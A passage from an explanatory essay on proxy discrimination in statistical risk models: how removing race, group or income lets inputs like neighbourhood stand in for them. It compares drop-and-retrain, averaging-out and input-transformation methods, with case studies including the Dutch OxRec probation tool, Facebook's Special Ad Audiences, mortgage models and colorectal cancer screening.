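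*Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2025) gives a more general rule that covers models of any form. The best prediction without an attribute is an average of the predictions with it, weighted by the probability of each group given the other inputs. For North, that is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 12% = 7.2%. Removing group as an input therefore lowers the score of everyone in group B and raises the score of everyone in group A. The change is largest for people who live mainly among the other group. A group B member's score falls from 12% to 7.2% in North but only to 10.8% in South. A group A member's score rises from 6% to 10.8% in South but only to 7.2% in North.

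Suppose instead that police record 30% of reoffending in North and 60% in South, regardless of group. The scores are then 6% in North and 12% in South, and the group averages are 7.2% and 10.8%, a gap of 3.6 points. Adding group to the model or removing it would not change the scores, because neighbourhood already accounts for the whole difference in the records.

The gaps depend on how separately the groups live:

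| Share of each group in its main neighbourhood | Gap after deleting group, if recording differs by group | Gap with or without group, if recording differs by neighbourhood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 60% | 0.24 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 2.16 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 3.84 | 4.8 |
| 100% | 6 | 6 |

Excluding the protected input works well when police treat the groups differently and neighbourhood is a weak proxy for group. If police instead treat the neighbourhoods differently, excluding it has no effect, and even moderate segregation produces a noticeable gap between the groups.

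Comparing the weights before and after deletion will not reveal every such problem. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) describes an audit that fits a model with and without the protected attribute and flags an input as a substitute for that attribute if the input's weight is smaller when the attribute is available. The audit would flag neighbourhood when recording differs by group, because its weight rises from 0 to 3.6 points when group is removed, but not when recording differs by neighbourhood, because its weight is 6 points in both models, although the gap is larger. Tschantz points out another weakness. Ridge regression, which spreads weight over overlapping inputs, gives two identical inputs a weight of 0.5 each but gives either one alone a weight of 1, so each would look like a proxy for the other.

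Zhang and colleagues count a price as free of discrimination if the attribute adds nothing once the other inputs are known. That definition makes sense for an insurer, which wants to predict the claims it will pay. If the same definition were applied to arrests, the 3.6-point gap would also count as free of discrimination, even though the gap comes entirely from police recording.

Deleting neighbourhood as well would give everyone in this example a score of 9% and close the gap. It could also make the score a better measure of behaviour, for the reason Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give for leaving location out of models trained on arrests. But a real tool would still use prior arrests as an input, which police would have recorded just as unequally.

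### Many weak inputs can add up to a strong one

A single neighbourhood question is a fairly crude proxy. With more inputs, a model can separate the groups much better, even if each input is only weakly related to group membership. Suppose that each input follows a bell curve in both groups, that the groups' averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, and that the inputs are unrelated within each group. Given a random person from each group, a model using one such input can tell which person belongs to group B 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. With 10 inputs it is right 67% of the time, with 50 inputs 84%, and with 100 inputs 92%. Real inputs overlap in the information they carry, so accuracy usually improves more slowly.

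*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, uses web browsing to show how other inputs can stand in for gender. Women in the United States were slightly more likely than men to visit pinterest.com. One visit reveals little about a visitor's gender, but a whole browsing history contains many such hints. If a developer removes gender from a model that used it, retraining can produce essentially the same model from these hints. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the fitting procedure keeps whatever improves prediction.

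*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) found that 58 of a model's 90 inputs together formed a proxy with an association of 0.85 with race, compared with 0.73 for the strongest single input. Exempting any one input from the search made little difference, because related inputs still formed proxies that were nearly as strong. The strongest proxy had an influence of only 0.34 on the predictions, by the paper's measure, while another combination had a weaker association with race, 0.40, but an influence of 14.5. Both association and influence matter, because an input can reveal race without affecting the score much.

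That model was linear, and more flexible models can also use interactions. A linear model adds a fixed amount for being young and another for living in South. A decision tree can treat young people in South as a separate category, which helps if that combination predicts group membership better than age and neighbourhood added together.

*Classification* notes that a short, hand-picked list of inputs may contain no good substitute for the protected attribute if researchers choose inputs that are roughly independent of one another. Pennsylvania's seven inputs should therefore reveal less about race than hundreds of database fields would. But a short list can still include criminal history, which unequal recording directly affects.

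### Label bias does more harm when proxies are strong

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, tested how proxies and label bias interact. They used seven datasets, one of them with two protected attributes, and left the protected attribute out of the inputs in all eight resulting settings.

They added label bias by switching a chosen share of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels, such as "did not reoffend" or "earns over $50,000", to unfavourable ones. They did this only in the data used to build the models, not in the test data. They then compared true positive rates, here the share of people with a favourable recorded outcome for whom the model also predicted one. To measure proxy strength, they trained a second model to predict the protected attribute from the remaining inputs and calculated its AUC.

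The table shows their results for logistic regression, except for the two image datasets, where it shows results for neural networks. Each gap is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's, averaged over ten runs.

| Data and protected attribute | AUC for recovering the attribute | Gap, no labels switched | Gap, 20% switched | Gap, all switched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
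| Chest X-rays, gender | over 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult (US census), marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime rates of US communities, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult (US census), gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin photographs, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
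| Folktables (US census), race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The gap between groups grew most where the protected attribute was easiest to recover from the other inputs. In the Adult data, the model had no gender column, but switching all of women's favourable labels to unfavourable cut their true positive rate from 53% to 5%, while men's only fell from 61% to 60%. The remaining inputs identified women so well that the false labels affected the model's predictions almost exclusively for them. In the COMPAS and Folktables data, no amount of switching changed the gap by a statistically significant amount.

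The COMPAS result is less reassuring than the gap suggests. Switching all the labels made every Black defendant in the training data appear as a reoffender. The model had only weak information about who was Black, so its predictions became harsher for everyone. Among people whose records showed no reoffence, the share with a correct prediction fell from 85% to 22% for white defendants and from 68% to 7% for Black defendants. The difference stayed at about 15 points, but white defendants had been 1.25 times as likely as Black defendants to get a correct favourable prediction and were now about three times as likely.

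The eight settings differ in more than proxy strength, including the size of the disadvantaged group and the kind of outcome. Ceccon and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test on Adult, with gender as the protected attribute, and on Folktables. They removed the input most strongly correlated with the protected attribute, retrained the models, and repeated this until the remaining inputs predicted the attribute no better than guessing. As proxies grew weaker, switched labels had less effect on the gap, especially in Adult, where the proxies had been strong. Removing inputs also removes information about the outcome, so some of the improvement may come from the models being worse at distinguishing between people in general.

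Removing the disadvantaged group from the training data altogether usually made little difference to the gap when the labels were correct. When 20% of the favourable labels were switched, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight settings. Most of those improvements were smaller than the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence for leaving anyone out. They do suggest that adding more records from a disadvantaged group will not help much if the labels are wrong.

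Ceccon and colleagues call their test data unbiased, meaning only that they added no further bias to it. The COMPAS test set still contains historical records of reoffending, including any inequality introduced by policing. The results therefore measure the harm from the added label bias, not the amount of bias already in the records. The researchers also switched labels by group, as in the first version of the North and South example. If the errors had followed neighbourhoods instead, having only weak proxies for race would have offered less protection.

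An agency cannot apply the COMPAS figure of 0.69 to its own system, because the figure describes a short list of inputs: age, sex, prior record, charge severity, several measures of time in custody and a risk category from the COMPAS software. The list has no address, job or income, and adding an address could make race much easier to recover. The agency has to measure proxy strength again for each dataset and each list of inputs. Asking only whether proxies exist is of little use because, as Tschantz argues, banning every input with some connection to a protected attribute would forbid almost all prediction.

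### How other inputs reveal income

The same formula applies when an agency leaves out income. Tschantz quotes a report by the US Federal Trade Commission, which warned that an included variable can act as a statistical proxy for excluded "race, ethnicity, or income". Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, name postcode, employment history and spending as common proxies for both race and socioeconomic background in credit scoring, though they do not measure how strong these are. Court and probation files contain several more:

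| Input | Why it reveals income | Why it might predict re-arrest for other reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employment | Most people live mainly on their wages | Steady work may reduce offending |
| Housing | People with little money are more likely to rent, move often or have no home | Police encounter people who live on the street more often |
| Neighbourhood | Rents and house prices separate people by income | Police patrol some areas more heavily |
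| Type of lawyer | US courts appoint lawyers for defendants who cannot afford one | The quality of the defence may affect convictions |
| Unpaid fines | Poorer people have more trouble paying | In some places, failing to pay can itself lead to arrest |

The last column corresponds to b in the formula, and the link with income adds cd to it. Suppose that people with low incomes are 10 percentage points more likely to be re-arrested than other people with the same fines record, and that an unpaid fine adds 2 points at any income. Suppose also that 70% of people with unpaid fines have low incomes, compared with 30% of everyone else, so d is 0.4. When the agency removes income, the weight on an unpaid fine rises from 2 points to 2 + 10 × 0.4 = 6. A well-paid person with an unpaid fine also gets the extra 4 points, while a poor person with no unpaid fines avoids part of the penalty for having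 a low income.

Income is the label in the Adult data, so the data give an idea of how well ordinary information predicts it. Ceccon and colleagues' logistic regression used other census answers to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, with a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for people above and below that threshold, so guessing would give 0.5. The model missed about four in ten of the men who earned more than $50,000 and nearly half of the women who did. A court's data could give a better or worse result, because the Adult data come from the 1994 US census and separating high earners from everyone else is a different task from separating poor defendants from slightly less poor ones.

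Income can also stand in for ethnicity. Suppose that 60% of group B and 30% of group A have low incomes, and that police recording differs by group, as in the first North and South example. After the agency removes group as an input, income alone would preserve about 0.5 points of the 6-point gap. This is much less than the 2.16 points that neighbourhood preserves, because many people in both groups have similar incomes. Using both income and neighbourhood would preserve about 2.4 points if they are unrelated within each group.

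Ethnicity can also reveal something about income. *Classification* describes a hypothetical company that predicts people's incomes from their DNA. Genes reveal ancestry, and ancestry correlates with income in countries such as the United States, so the predictions would be better than guessing even without any financial information. An agency that deletes income but keeps ethnicity, or a good proxy for it, therefore keeps some information about income.

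Many files have no income field, a problem that often doesn't arise with race. An agency may therefore truthfully say that its model ignores income but have no data from which to calculate c or d.

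## Ways of taking an attribute out of a model

A developer can exclude an attribute from a model in several ways. One is to delete its column, and another is to delete its strongest proxies as well. The developer can also keep the attribute during training, then give everyone its average value when scoring. A fourth method is to transform the other inputs until they no longer predict the attribute. The same person can receive quite different scores depending on the method.

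The table applies these methods to two groups, A, who live mostly in North, and B, who live mostly in South. Both groups reoffend at the same rate, so any gap between their average scores does not reflect a real difference in reoffending.

| Procedure | Gap if police recording differs by group | Gap if recording differs by neighbourhood | When the agency needs to know people's group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
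| Keep group as an input | 6 points | 3.6 points | Training and scoring |
| Drop group and retrain | 2.16 | 3.6 | Never |
| Drop group and neighbourhood, and retrain | 0 | 0 | When looking for proxies |
| Train with group, then average it out | 0 | 3.6 | Training |
| Transform neighbourhood | 0 | 0 | Training and scoring |

### Dropping the attribute and retraining

Most agencies delete the attribute and refit the model to the remaining inputs. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, reviewed eight tools that US police, courts and parole boards use, and found that all eight leave out race.

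Refitting the model without the protected attribute is easy to do and check. The agency needs no data on race, and two people who give the same answers get the same score. Refitting also lets the remaining inputs predict the records as well as they can.

The drawback of deleting an attribute is that inputs correlated with it take on some of its weight. Yang and Dobbie show this with invented data on 100 defendants, half of them Black and half white, where 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white ones have a criminal record. In a model that includes race, having a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted chance of missing a court date, and being Black adds 33.0. When they drop race and refit the model, the weight on having a record rises to 70.7 points. The extra 16.6 points come from the correlation between having a record and being Black, but the model also adds them for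 white defendants with a record.

Developers sometimes report that dropping race barely reduced accuracy. The MacArthur study, which predicted violence by psychiatric patients after discharge, reported that its models with and without race "differed only trivially" in accuracy. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave a similar reason for leaving race out of a tool that screens reports of child abuse. Such a result could mean that race never mattered much to the predictions, or that the other inputs replaced it almost perfectly. Accuracy would be the same in both cases, so it is not evidence that a model has become neutral.

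### Dropping the strongest proxies as well

An agency can measure how closely each remaining input is associated with the attribute, delete the most closely associated ones and retrain the model. The US Parole Commission did something similar with its Salient Factor Score, a tool for parole decisions. Early versions used employment, education, housing and family circumstances. According to Yang and Dobbie, the commission later removed these because they were "heavily correlated with race" and it considered their use unjust.

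Deleting an input works best when it predicts the label mainly because of how police record crime, which is why Zanger-Tishler and colleagues sometimes favour leaving out location. It works badly when the input carries real information about behaviour, because the model loses that information too. In the neighbourhood example, deleting both inputs closes the gap only because it leaves the model with no information to base predictions on.

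Deleting one proxy also shifts weight to another proxy. If the model in that example still had income as an input, removing both group and neighbourhood would leave about half a point of the 6-point gap.

Deciding where to stop removing inputs is also hard. Six of the eight tools that Yang and Dobbie reviewed leave out education, employment or both, but all eight include criminal history. That choice is odd if the aim is to reduce racial gaps, because in Skeem and Lowenkamp's study, criminal history contributed far more to the gap between Black and White people's scores than education and employment did.

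Deleting every input associated with race would leave a model with almost no inputs. In *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, Johndrow and Lum (2017) tested six inputs from the Florida court data that journalists had collected to study COMPAS: age, sex, adult convictions or charges, and three variables counting juvenile charges. All six were associated with race. With thousands of defendants, even a weak association will be statistically significant, so a developer who uses this method has to decide how strong an association must be before an input is deleted, and justify that threshold.

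### Training with the attribute, then averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a method that removes proxy effects without banning the proxies, and which they say keeps more accuracy than a ban would. It has two steps:

1. Train the model on all the inputs, including the protected attribute: y = a + bX + cG.
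2. When scoring, replace each person's own G with the average of G over the whole population.

In a linear model, the second step adds the same amount to everyone's score, which keeps the average prediction at the right level without changing anyone's rank. The weight b is still the one estimated with the attribute present, so it doesn't include the extra term that omitting the attribute would create. For a nonlinear model, the developer can calculate each person's score as if they belonged to each group in turn, then average the scores, weighting each by that group's share of the whole population.

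In the neighbourhood example, suppose that police record the two groups' offences at different rates. The trained model gives neighbourhood no weight and adds 6 percentage points for membership of group B. Half the population belongs to group B, so averaging over group gives everyone a score of 6% + 6% × 0.5 = 9%, and the false gap disappears. Dropping group gave North 7.2% because the score reflected North's own mix of 80% group A and 20% group B. Averaging uses the overall 50/50 mix everywhere, so address no longer affects the score as a proxy for group.

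If police recording differs by neighbourhood instead, the trained model puts no weight on group, so there is nothing to average out and the 3.6-point gap between the groups stays.

Averaging removes only the part of the score that comes directly from group membership. A difference between groups can remain through criminal history, as it can through neighbourhood. If 6% of group A and 12% of group B have a prior arrest because of unequal recording, and a prior arrest adds 20 points, group B's average score is still 1.2 points higher after averaging.

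The next table works out individual scores from the weights in Yang and Dobbie's invented data.

| Defendant | Race used | Race dropped | Race averaged out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White, no record | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| White, with a record | 58% | 82% | 74% |
| Black, no record | 37% | 11% | 20% |
| Black, with a record | 91% | 82% | 74% |
| Gap between the groups' averages | 60 points | 35 points | 27 points |

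Dropping race accounts for most of the reduction here, and averaging takes off another 8 points. Yang and Dobbie regard the remaining 27 points as warranted because the difference in how many people have records is real. That is reasonable if the records reflect conduct, but if they reflect policing, some of the 27 points are as false as the gap between North and South. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge that their methods do not correct errors in inputs or labels, and recommend looking for better measures.

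They also propose a variant in which the model is trained on white people only and the weights are applied to everyone, because they reason that police records may describe white people's behaviour more accurately. In the invented data, this gives a record a weight of 66.6 points and leaves a gap of 33 points. The gap is larger than the one averaging leaves because a record predicts missed court dates more strongly among the white defendants.

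The variant could also backfire. If police record a smaller share of white people's offences than of Black people's, each arrest on a white person's record represents more offending. A weight learned from white people would then overstate how much offending a Black person's arrests represent, and Black people would also have more arrests for the same conduct.

Yang and Dobbie tested both of their methods on data from New York City's pretrial system, where the law at the time allowed judges to set bail only to make sure that defendants returned to court. They found substantial proxy effects in nearly all the commonly used types of algorithm. They calculated from the court data that both methods would have substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with those algorithms. The calculation does not show how judges would have responded to the new scores.

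Averaging makes predictions less accurate for each group when the groups really differ. Women in Pennsylvania's data reoffended less often than men, so a model that averaged out sex would raise women's predicted risk above their actual rate and lower men's below theirs. An agency should want this only if it distrusts the recorded difference, or if it thinks nobody should get a higher score for belonging to a group even when the difference is real.

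This method raises a legal problem because the developer has to use race to build the model. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) list requiring statistical models of this kind as a possible remedy for proxy discrimination, but they also wrote, in a passage Yang and Dobbie quote, that the process "explicitly discriminates" to prevent the effects of discrimination. Yang and Dobbie reply that although race affects the model's weights, two defendants who differ only in race get the same prediction. They point out that US courts have allowed police to use race in descriptions of suspects and the government to collect it in the census. Neither use closely resembles a risk score, so the legal question remains open.

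At least one agency seems to have tried the training step. Yang and Dobbie say they know of no tool in use that works as they propose, but they quote an interim report by the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing in a footnote. The commission had found that race and county predicted reoffending. It left both out of its risk scale but controlled for them when estimating the effects of the other inputs. If it then based the scale's points on those estimates, the scale would rank people much as averaging does.

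### Transforming the other inputs

Johndrow and Lum go further and aim for scores whose distribution is the same for every race. Simplified, their procedure works like this:

1. Take one input, such as the number of prior offences, and find where each person ranks within their own racial group.
2. Replace the person's number with the one at the same rank in the whole population. Someone at the 90th percentile of their group gets the value at the 90th percentile overall.
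3. Move to the next input and do the same, but rank each person among people who share both their race and their adjusted values on the earlier inputs.
4. Train an ordinary model on the adjusted inputs, without race.

The third step is necessary because two inputs can reveal race together even if neither does so alone. In a simulation with two inputs, adjusting each one separately left a visible difference between the groups' predictions, but adjusting them in sequence almost removed it.

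Many people have the same number of prior offences, so they share a range of percentiles. The procedure picks a random point in that range for each person. So that no one's score depends on a single random draw, Johndrow and Lum create 50 adjusted datasets and average the predictions.

Neighbourhood has only two values, which makes the effect easy to follow. In group A, 800 people live in North and 200 in South, and in group B the numbers are reversed. The procedure relabels 300 of group A's North residents as South, and 300 of group B's South residents as North, so that each group is split evenly. If police recording differs by neighbourhood, a model trained on the new labels predicts 7.8% for North and 10.2% for South. Averaged over many random relabellings, people's scores are:

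| Actual neighbourhood | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| South | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| Group average | 9% | 9% |

The gap between the groups is gone, which averaging could not achieve. But within each group, people in South still score 1.5 points more than people in North, although they all behave alike. Two people at the same address also get different scores if they belong to different groups. The agency has to know each person's group to calculate a score, so Yang and Dobbie's defence, that race never changes an individual's prediction, does not apply to this method.

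Johndrow and Lum applied it to the Florida data, with re-arrest within two years as the label. When they only left race out, the predictions for Black defendants were much higher, with many more of them above 50%. After the transformation, the distributions for the different races were nearly identical. The AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71, compared with a reported 0.70 for COMPAS itself. They then flagged everyone whose predicted chance of re-arrest was above 50%:

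| | Black | White | Hispanic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate, race dropped | 24% | 13% | 12% |
| False positive rate, inputs transformed | 18% | 22% | 19% |
| Share of flagged people re-arrested, race dropped | 71% | 67% | 66% |
| Share of flagged people re-arrested, inputs transformed | 75% | 63% | 65% |

The false positive rates are closer together than before, partly because more white and Hispanic people were wrongly flagged. The white rate is now the highest of the three. Three-quarters of flagged Black defendants were re-arrested, compared with fewer than two-thirds of flagged white defendants, so a flag does not indicate the same likelihood of re-arrest for each group. Someone comparing only the AUC, which barely changed, could miss this considerable shift in errors.

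Johndrow and Lum would answer that these comparisons rely on re-arrest, which they consider a biased measure. Nobody knows how large the bias is, so they suggest assuming that all races reoffend equally until there is good evidence to the contrary. The method depends on this assumption, which is easiest to defend for drug offences, where they cite research finding similar drug use among Black and white Americans but far higher arrest rates for Black users. It is harder to defend for robbery, where victims' descriptions of offenders roughly match the arrest figures. If the groups do reoffend at different rates, for example because one is poorer, the method will underestimate risk in the group with the higher rate. Underestimating risk may be acceptable when a high score leads to detention, but less so when it leads to help with housing.

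An agency could get a similar result more simply by flagging the same percentage of each group. Johndrow and Lum give three reasons to prefer the transformation. Several organisations could build models from one adjusted dataset without repeating the work. The method can also handle an attribute without natural groups, such as parental income, where any cut-off would treat people just above and just below it differently. And it can protect several attributes at once, even when very few people share some combinations of them. But it takes skill, because the developer has to model every input's relationship with race. Johndrow and Lum advise against automating this modelling.

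### OxRec: averaging in practice

The Dutch probation service has used a form of averaging since 2018 in OxRec, the tool its officers fill in when advising prosecutors and courts. The Justice and Security Inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined it in a February 2026 report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*.

Researchers at the University of Oxford developed OxRec from data on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The original had 15 inputs, including migration background. Before adopting it, the Dutch probation service asked the developers to test it on data from 2011 and 2012 on 15,401 Dutch people. It ranked them less accurately than the Swedish prisoners, with an AUC of 0.68 instead of 0.75, and greatly overestimated their risk of reoffending. The developers lowered all the predictions by a constant factor but kept the Swedish weights. In 2023 and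 2024, officers used the tool more than 43,500 times a year.

The probation service did not want to use migration background, because treating people differently by ethnicity would conflict with the Dutch constitution. So the Dutch version gives every person 30.75% of the weight that the Swedish model attached to having a migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had one. This is Pope and Sydnor's second step, except that the average comes from another country's prisoners. Using the Swedish average does little harm, because it adds the same amount to every person's total and the developers then reset the overall level using Dutch data.

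The Inspectorate objected to this way of removing an input. It argued that developers estimate all the weights together, so removing one input affects the correct value of every other weight, and the proper way to remove it is to retrain the model. The service could have done this during the Dutch test, or later with the data it had collected since 2018. But by the economists' argument, retraining OxRec without migration background could increase the weights on neighbourhood and income to make up for its absence.

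Retraining without the attribute gives the best predictions from the remaining inputs, partly by letting them stand in for the missing one. Averaging prevents that but loses some accuracy. An agency that removes ethnicity to keep it from affecting scores should prefer averaging.

The Inspectorate's objection is much stronger for the other input that the Dutch version lacks, severe mental illness such as psychosis. The service left it out because the Dutch test data did not include it. The software scores everyone as if they had no such illness, so people who have one get scores that are too low. The service had no reason to keep this information out of the score, so it would have lost nothing by letting related inputs reflect some of it.

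There are also good reasons to retrain OxRec that are unrelated to removing inputs. The Swedish data are old and describe only prisoners, while the Dutch service also assesses suspects and people serving sentences in the community. Eleven of the 13 remaining inputs are defined differently in the Netherlands. In Sweden, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, but Dutch officers also count volunteering and looking after children. The service could retrain on Dutch data with migration background included, then average its effect out of the predictions. This would update the weights without causing proxies to pick up the effect of migration background, though the service would need lawful access to that information for training.

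Averaging, even if done perfectly, would not resolve critics' complaint about OxRec. The Dutch version kept a neighbourhood score and a person's income level, each with its own weight. Averaging does not change those weights, just as in the example where police recording differs by neighbourhood.

In 2020, Gijs van Dijck, a law professor at Maastricht University, warned that the neighbourhood score in the recidivism prediction tool OxRec could indirectly indicate ethnicity, because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. He did not claim to have found ethnic profiling, but said in Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec* that nobody knew whether the model used it. He thought it better to stop using OxRec for the time being.

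The probation service replied that the Dutch version included no question about ethnicity. The minister responsible told parliament that the neighbourhood score selected people by socioeconomic status, not by race or origin. Neither reply addresses the warning, because an input can measure socioeconomic status and still carry information about ethnicity. The service also argued that the neighbourhood score changed predictions by only 0 to 2% on average. The Inspectorate countered that an input with so little effect probably does not improve the tool enough to justify its use.

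The Inspectorate applied a standard from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which classifies both neighbourhood score and income level as likely proxies for race or nationality. An agency may use these inputs only if it shows that they substantially improve the tool, that no reasonable alternative exists and that the benefits outweigh the harm. It must also keep monitoring the tool's quality. The probation service had not even compared OxRec's performance with and without the two inputs. The Inspectorate concluded that the inputs could lead to discrimination and that using them without meeting the conditions was prohibited.

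The Inspectorate found that the probation service used likely proxies without the required justification. It did not compare scores or errors by ethnicity or migration background, and it notes that the service had not investigated such differences either. It is still unknown whether people with a migration background got higher scores than others with the same risk.

The software faults received much of the attention, but they are a separate matter. The programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and people outside prison, which lowered prisoners' scores and raised the others. They had also entered the weight for drug problems as 0.512 instead of 0.571. The Inspectorate estimated that OxRec put about 21% of cases in the wrong risk category for general reoffending, with 14.4% rated too low and 6.7% too high. For violent reoffending, it estimated that about 6% were in the wrong category.

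The Inspectorate ran the calculation once for each of the about 2.9 million possible combinations of answers, however rare in practice, so the 21% is a share of combinations, not of the people officers assessed. A result counts as "wrong" if it differs from the result of the intended formula, whether or not OxRec correctly predicted what someone did. The comparison also includes the effect of leaving out migration background and severe mental illness, so some of the 21% may come from the deliberate decision not to score people by their background, which few would call a fault.

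The probation service stopped using OxRec on February 12, 2026. By then it had corrected the swapped formulas, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). Officers continued to assess risk without the tool, and colleagues checked their advice. The ministry said that the service would investigate whether the neighbourhood and income inputs discriminate, and intended to bring OxRec back once the improvements were complete. The ministry expected to update parliament in autumn 2026.

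The service's director, Jessica Westerik, defended the earlier decision to keep neighbourhood and income as inputs, saying there had been enough scientific evidence that they were relevant, as reported in DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). The government took a similar position in March, in written answers published as the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026). State secretary Van Bruggen agreed that ignoring such factors could make risk estimates less realistic. Van Bruggen wrote that distinctions based on neighbourhood and income could be justified under strict conditions, and that the service would remove the inputs only if the distinction turned out to be unjustified. To meet those conditions, the service would have to show not only that the inputs predict reoffending, but also how much accuracy OxRec loses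 without them and how they affect the scores of people with a migration background.

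## What happened when protected inputs were left out

Researchers have compared several other systems with and without an attribute, a test that OxRec lacked, and the results conflict. Leaving the attribute out sometimes changed almost nothing, sometimes narrowed the gap between groups, and sometimes took help away from the people it was meant to protect.

### Facebook's audiences without gender, age or race

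Facebook let advertisers upload a list of people and found other users who resembled them, which it called a Lookalike Audience. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued the company over discrimination in housing ads. Facebook settled a year later and agreed to build a second version of the tool for housing, job and credit ads. This version, Special Ad Audiences, ignores age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip code and the "interested in" field, but otherwise works the same way.

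*Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) reports a rare test of exclusion in a large commercial system, which the settlement made possible. The researchers uploaded lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, used both tools to build an audience from each list, and showed the same ad to both audiences. Facebook reported the gender and age of the people who saw it. When the list contained only women, the ordinary tool's audience was 96.1% women and the audience from the tool without gender was 91.2% women. When it contained only men, the audiences were over 99% and over 95% men, respectively. When it contained people aged 18 to 24, the average age was about 22 with either tool.

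Facebook does not report race, so the researchers estimated how much each audience overlapped with large lists of North Carolina voters whose race they knew.

| Uploaded list | Tool | Share of known Black voters in the audience | Share of known white voters in the audience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
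| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this run, the racial skew was, if anything, larger in the restricted tool. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 new lists for each race, the skew was slightly smaller in the restricted tool. Most people in the audiences were not on the voter lists, so their race is unknown, and Sapiezynski and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

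A list made up only of women is close to the hardest possible test for exclusion. The tool has to find people who resemble those on the list, and they are all women, so the label is almost the same as gender. In a risk score, gender or race accounts for much less of the label. A more realistic test used a list of Facebook's own employees, as if the company were advertising for more people like its staff. The Special Ad audience was 88% men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. The researchers did not report a Lookalike audience for the same employees, so this test shows how much skew remained but not how much the exclusion removed.

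### Mortgages

In *Predictably Unequal* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues examined whether more powerful models can infer race from other inputs. They predicted default on US mortgages with traditional statistics and with machine learning. Their data covered about 10 million loans made between 2009 and 2013, according to their VoxEU column. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning.

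Fuster and colleagues considered two explanations for the unequal gains from machine learning. A model might infer a borrower's race from other inputs, which they call triangulation. Or its greater flexibility might let it fit the relationship between borrowers' finances and default more closely, with most of the gains going to other groups. According to *Credit Scores* (2024), a later study of default prediction, they attribute the inequality to flexibility. If they are right, a lender cannot prevent it by making race harder to infer.

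The quality of the inputs can also differ between groups. *How Costly is Noise* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that a widely used credit score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants, as measured by AUC. Removing race does not make a noisy credit history more accurate. A study of cancer screening found that adding race can help.

### When leaving race out reduced access to help

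Doctors ask patients whether relatives have had colorectal cancer, because a family history raises the risk. The answers are less reliable for Black patients in the United States, who are more likely not to know their family history or not to have been asked about it. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested how this affects a risk score. They followed 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69.1% of them Black, and predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported a family history, compared with 8.4% of white participants, although Black participants developed the disease slightly more often.

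The researchers built one model without race and one with it. The second could also weight family history differently for each racial group.

| | Race left out | Race included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rise in the odds of cancer with a reported family history, white participants | 26% | 80% |
| Rise in the odds of cancer with a reported family history, Black participants | 26% | 2% |
| AUC, Black participants | 0.608 | 0.611 |
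| AUC, white participants | 0.612 | 0.613 |
| Black share of the half with the highest predicted risk | 66.1% | 74.4% |

Without race, the model had to give family history a single weight for everyone, a compromise between the two groups. "No family history" therefore counted equally as a sign of low risk for both groups, although for many Black participants it meant only that their family history was unknown. As a result, the model underestimated Black participants' risk. If a clinic screened the half of people with the highest predicted risk, leaving race out would replace 83 Black people with white people for every 1,000 screened. AUC barely changed, and at about 0.61, neither model ranked people well.

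These findings are fairly convincing because the label is cancer itself, which the researchers identified from surveys, state registries and death records. The difference in how well family history predicted cancer also remained when they controlled for education, income and insurance, and when they defined the outcome in other ways. Zink and colleagues warn that adding race may not help if the label is biased.

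That warning matters for criminal records. A model given people's group and trained on a trustworthy label could discount arrests that result from heavier policing, much as the cancer model discounted family history. If the same model were trained to predict re-arrest, it would instead raise the scores of the more heavily policed group, which is the mistake Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe when neighbourhood is an input.

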